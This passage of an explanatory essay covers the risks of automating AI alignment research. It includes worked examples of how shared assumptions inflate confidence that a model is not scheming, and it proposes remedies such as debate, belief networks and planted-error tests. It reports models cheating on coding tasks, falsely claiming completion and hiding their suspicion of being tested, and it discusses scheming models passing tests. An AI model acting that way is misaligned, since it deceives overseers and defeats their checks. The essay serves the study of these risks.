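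Somebody also has to combine many results into one probability. This can go badly wrong even if every result is correct and its uncertainty is reported honestly, because the results may all be open to doubt for the same reason. The paper's term for this is "aggregation-level failure".

Work that looks precise also involves fuzzy judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret the model's actions and what to report. Later in the plan, agents would also invent the measures. People chose the score that Anthropic's agents tried to raise, but if an agent had designed a flawed score, the flaw would have affected all the research that used it.

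### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research also contains both types of error. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to spot.

Developers train models partly on human approval, and this optimization pressure removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. Now suppose training cuts the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones alone. The reviewers find 11 and miss 19. The errors they find have dropped by 85%, but the ones they miss have dropped by only about a quarter, so the research has improved much less than it seems to have.

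Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't make and reviewers wouldn't think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The filename is easy to fix once someone notices it, but other clues may be invisible to people, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from its subtle features.

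The third reason is correlated errors. Human reviewers share biases and research teams share methods, but agents can also share parameters, data and a training process.

Volume makes this worse, because a larger body of research has more hidden connections and reviewers have less time for each part. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. If computing keeps growing at its current rate, Lermen expects that share to fall to one part in a million by 2030. But most of the text would be working notes that nobody needs to read, so the gap between finished papers and available readers would be smaller.

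Finally, the alignment of a system far more intelligent than people may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. This reason applies only to the later stages of the plan, while the other four could already matter.

The claim that AI errors will become harder to spot than human ones is a prediction, though the argument from optimization pressure seems strong. Models already make errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch.

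### Ten papers and one assumption

To show how combining evidence can go wrong, Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. They don't put numbers on the example, but made-up ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that "safe" and "scheming" are equally likely, and that each paper favors "safe" by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3, so the final odds in favor of "safe" are

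3^10 = 59,049 to 1

The chance that the model is scheming is then about 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of why AI models behave as they do. The assumption has a 20% chance of being false, in which case the papers carry no information, because they are favorable whether or not the model is safe. Suppose also that half of 1,000 new models are scheming and, for simplicity, that every paper about a safe model is favorable. If the assumption is true, a paper about a scheming model is favorable one time in three.

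| | Number of models | Models with ten favorable papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 500 |
| Scheming, and the assumption is true | 400 | almost none |
| Scheming, and the assumption is false | 100 | 100 |

Of the 600 models with ten favorable papers, 100 are scheming, so the risk is about 17%. That is almost 10,000 times the first estimate, although no paper contains an error in its own reasoning.

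Ten good results in a row are a reason to doubt the assumption, because a false assumption guarantees them. It is false for 200 of the 600 models (100 safe and 100 scheming), so the chance that it is false has risen from 20% to 33%. The chance that a model is scheming is half of that, about 17%, rather than 10%, which is half of the original 20%.

Adding more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly help. With a hundred papers, the risk would still be 17%, compared with less than 1 in 10^47 if the papers were independent. Using different assumptions or testing the shared one helps much more. In the following table, each assumption has a 20% chance of being false unless stated otherwise, and different assumptions fail independently.

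| What the ten papers rely on | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| no doubtful assumption | 0.002% |
| ten different assumptions, one per paper | 0.05% |
| two assumptions, with five papers each | 4% |
| one shared assumption | 17% |
| one shared assumption, with only a 2% chance of being false | 2% |

The example is simplified. Real assumptions can be partly false, the starting odds wouldn't be exactly even, and nobody would know that the chance of a false assumption was 20%. The 17% depends heavily on what happens if the assumption fails. If the papers' results were then random, like coin flips, ten favorable ones in a row would be rare, so the streak would be good evidence that the assumption was true, and the risk would be only about 0.03%. The most dangerous assumptions are therefore those whose failure would make every paper look reassuring.

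Almost any test of a model's behavior assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. A scheming model that recognized tests could pass all of them. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model showed internal signs of suspecting a test in 29% of transcripts but mentioned the suspicion in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed those internal signs, the model misbehaved modestly more often.

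Other evidence suggests that the effect is small so far. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The model became less suspicious and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, becoming less suspicious should have made it behave worse.

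### Why later correction may come too late

Science normally recovers from bad judgments because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where people can test most ideas, and less well in psychology. Recovery can also be slow. About seven years passed before anyone found the mistake in Voevodsky's "Cohomological Theory", though nobody was harmed in the meantime.

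The real test of a safety assessment is deployment. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not show what the drug does to people, while giving it to a patient is much more informative but may kill them.

Griffin thinks developers can get reasonably safe and direct feedback on research that makes AI more capable. A developer could have an agent trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and then try to increase a company's value. Each test is more realistic and more expensive than the one before, but a developer can survive a failure and try again. The equivalent test for alignment is to deploy a very powerful model and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to ask reviewers whether the research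 looks good, but Bowkis and colleagues don't trust the reviewers' judgment.

Not every wrong assessment would be a catastrophe, though. A reader of Griffin's post replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between models. If that lasts, a wrong assessment might first cause visible but minor trouble with a fairly weak model, and researchers could correct the assessment before the next model. Griffin lists the size of these gaps as one of the main open disagreements. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehavior is often easy to catch in current models, because their written reasoning tends to reveal their intentions. But they doubt this will hold for models beyond human level.

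The time available for a correction also matters. Lermen combines two trends: the computing power available for AI doubles about every 7 months, and the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8. Their combined effect, called effective compute, doubles every T months, where

1/T = 1/7 + 1/8

This gives a T of about 3.7 months. If researchers took a year to notice an error in an assessment, effective compute would have grown about ninefold by then, and several later models might already depend on the assessment.

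### How well can people judge the research?

One objection to the paper is that people won't take AI research at face value. A reader who knows that some of it is bad, but not which parts, will give each paper less weight. A million AI-written papers might then persuade people no more than a few thousand human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort, not false confidence.

Careful readers probably do behave like this, and it protects them against errors in single papers but not against shared errors. If a reader of the ten papers counts each as favoring "safe" by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the estimated risk is 1.7%, a tenth of the true 17%. After twenty papers it is 0.03%. With the shared assumption, the odds favoring "safe" can never exceed 5 to 1 however many papers there are, so the reader should limit how much the whole collection can prove as well as discounting each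 paper. People also tend to become less careful over time. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, which found that people check less once the first few rounds of output have turned out fine.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can test ideas with experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often never agree.

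Much of alignment research is ordinary science by this standard, and people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Carlsmith thinks it has some advantages over biology, because researchers can examine everything inside an AI model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. His first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, rather than a superintelligence, and people have a much better chance of evaluating work at their own level. Companies will also want AI to do biology and physics, so they have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating research in general.

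Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and then using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which would be evidence about level 3.

The evidence from such a test is ambiguous. A model that does well on level 2 may have learned to solve the problems, or it may have learned to write answers that people approve of. The two look the same as long as people can recognize a right answer, and differ only at level 3, where nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade.

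Carlsmith and the institute's team agree more than their titles suggest. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, and he accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment. He also warns that a mistake in a safety assessment, unlike most failed training runs, may not allow a second attempt. They differ on how much new conceptual work the first human-level AI researcher requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it needs no major conceptual advance and that more of today's experimental research would be enough. If he is right, people could make the hardest judgments themselves at that stage.

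Leike is hopeful for a related reason. He expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment is their own field. Where the models lack good judgment, he would have them try many things and repeat the most interesting results. But repetition would not remove errors that all copies of a model share. A reader's comment on his post adds that fuzzy judgment is spread across too many steps for people to check each one separately. An agent writing a program makes dozens of small choices, including which results to plot and which patterns to report.

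Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's August study, cite the institute's paper and argue that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine which methods work. This is a fair answer for failures that researchers can already measure, but someone still has to judge what a benchmark score implies about a more capable model. *Automation collapse*, an earlier post, also emphasizes this need for judgment. It argues that if tests are the only check on automated alignment research, people still have to work out why the tests deserve trust, which takes about as much work as showing that a method designed by people is safe. Even so, automation could make progress much faster.

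Tom Reed, introducing a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, says Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but that compelling evidence for them is lacking.

### Proposed remedies

Training agents on human ratings of their research wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reward errors that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want either to have agents learn good judgment on tasks that people can grade and carry it over to tasks that people can't, or to find better ways to grade the hard tasks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly requires AI systems to have good judgment even in areas with little or no feedback before they are handed the work. It also recommends handing over to models only slightly more capable than the job requires.

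**Breaking the assessment into parts.** In a debate, two AI models argue about a claim until they reach one decisive point, and a person only has to judge that point. This suits arguments such as proofs, in which each step follows from the last. But a safety assessment includes questions that experts may disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Someone also has to combine the answers. If two key results each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent and 10% if they always occur together. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this well.

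Leike reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 applying methods of this general kind to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so there was little for the methods to improve. The failure may therefore have more to do with the choice of tasks than with the methods.

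**Mapping the correlations.** A Bayesian belief network is a dependency graph with probabilities attached. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed using such networks in safety arguments. In the example, the shared assumption would be one point on the graph, linked to each of the ten papers, and the network would give the correct risk of 17%. But a network contains only the connections its builders thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks estimated how likely mortgages were to fail together from years in which house prices had mostly risen. The data didn't show what would happen when prices fell across the country, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

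Checking papers two at a time can also miss connections among three or more. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these statements are independent: the first coin is heads, the second is heads, and the two coins match. But if the first two are true, the third must be, so all three are true one time in four, not the one time in eight expected if all three were independent. A large body of research could contain many such connections. As future work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events, which would show whether the agents can handle correlations at all.

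Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent condense a large collection of AI-produced research into a few new papers that capture its findings. If the agent instead picked out the most important existing papers, people would have to trust its choice. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People could check a few papers much more carefully than thousands, and they might more easily notice an assumption that the originals share.

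This score measures how faithful the summary is, so it can't show whether the research is right. If all the original papers relied on a false assumption, a perfectly faithful summary would repeat their false conclusions. The paper proposes the score but leaves it for future research.

**Planting errors.** The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to plant some. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with help from other agents, tries to find them. Carlsmith proposes a similar test for conceptual research, in which researchers would give subtly bad philosophical arguments to people who can't spot the flaws unaided and see whether AI assistance helps.

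Suppose a team plants 50 errors, and the reviewers find 40 of them (80%) along with 12 real errors. If they also caught 80% of the real errors, there were 15, and 3 remain undetected. But optimization pressure could make the real errors much harder to spot than the planted ones. If the reviewers caught only 20% of the real errors, there were 60, and 48 remain undetected. The exercise therefore gives a useful warning when reviewers do badly, but much weaker reassurance when they do well.

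*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an earlier plan to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them and see whether they noticed. The plan's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form. The closest attempt the author knows of is a study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which several teams looked for a hidden problem in a single model that other researchers had tampered with. Finding errors spread across a large body of research is a different task and probably harder.
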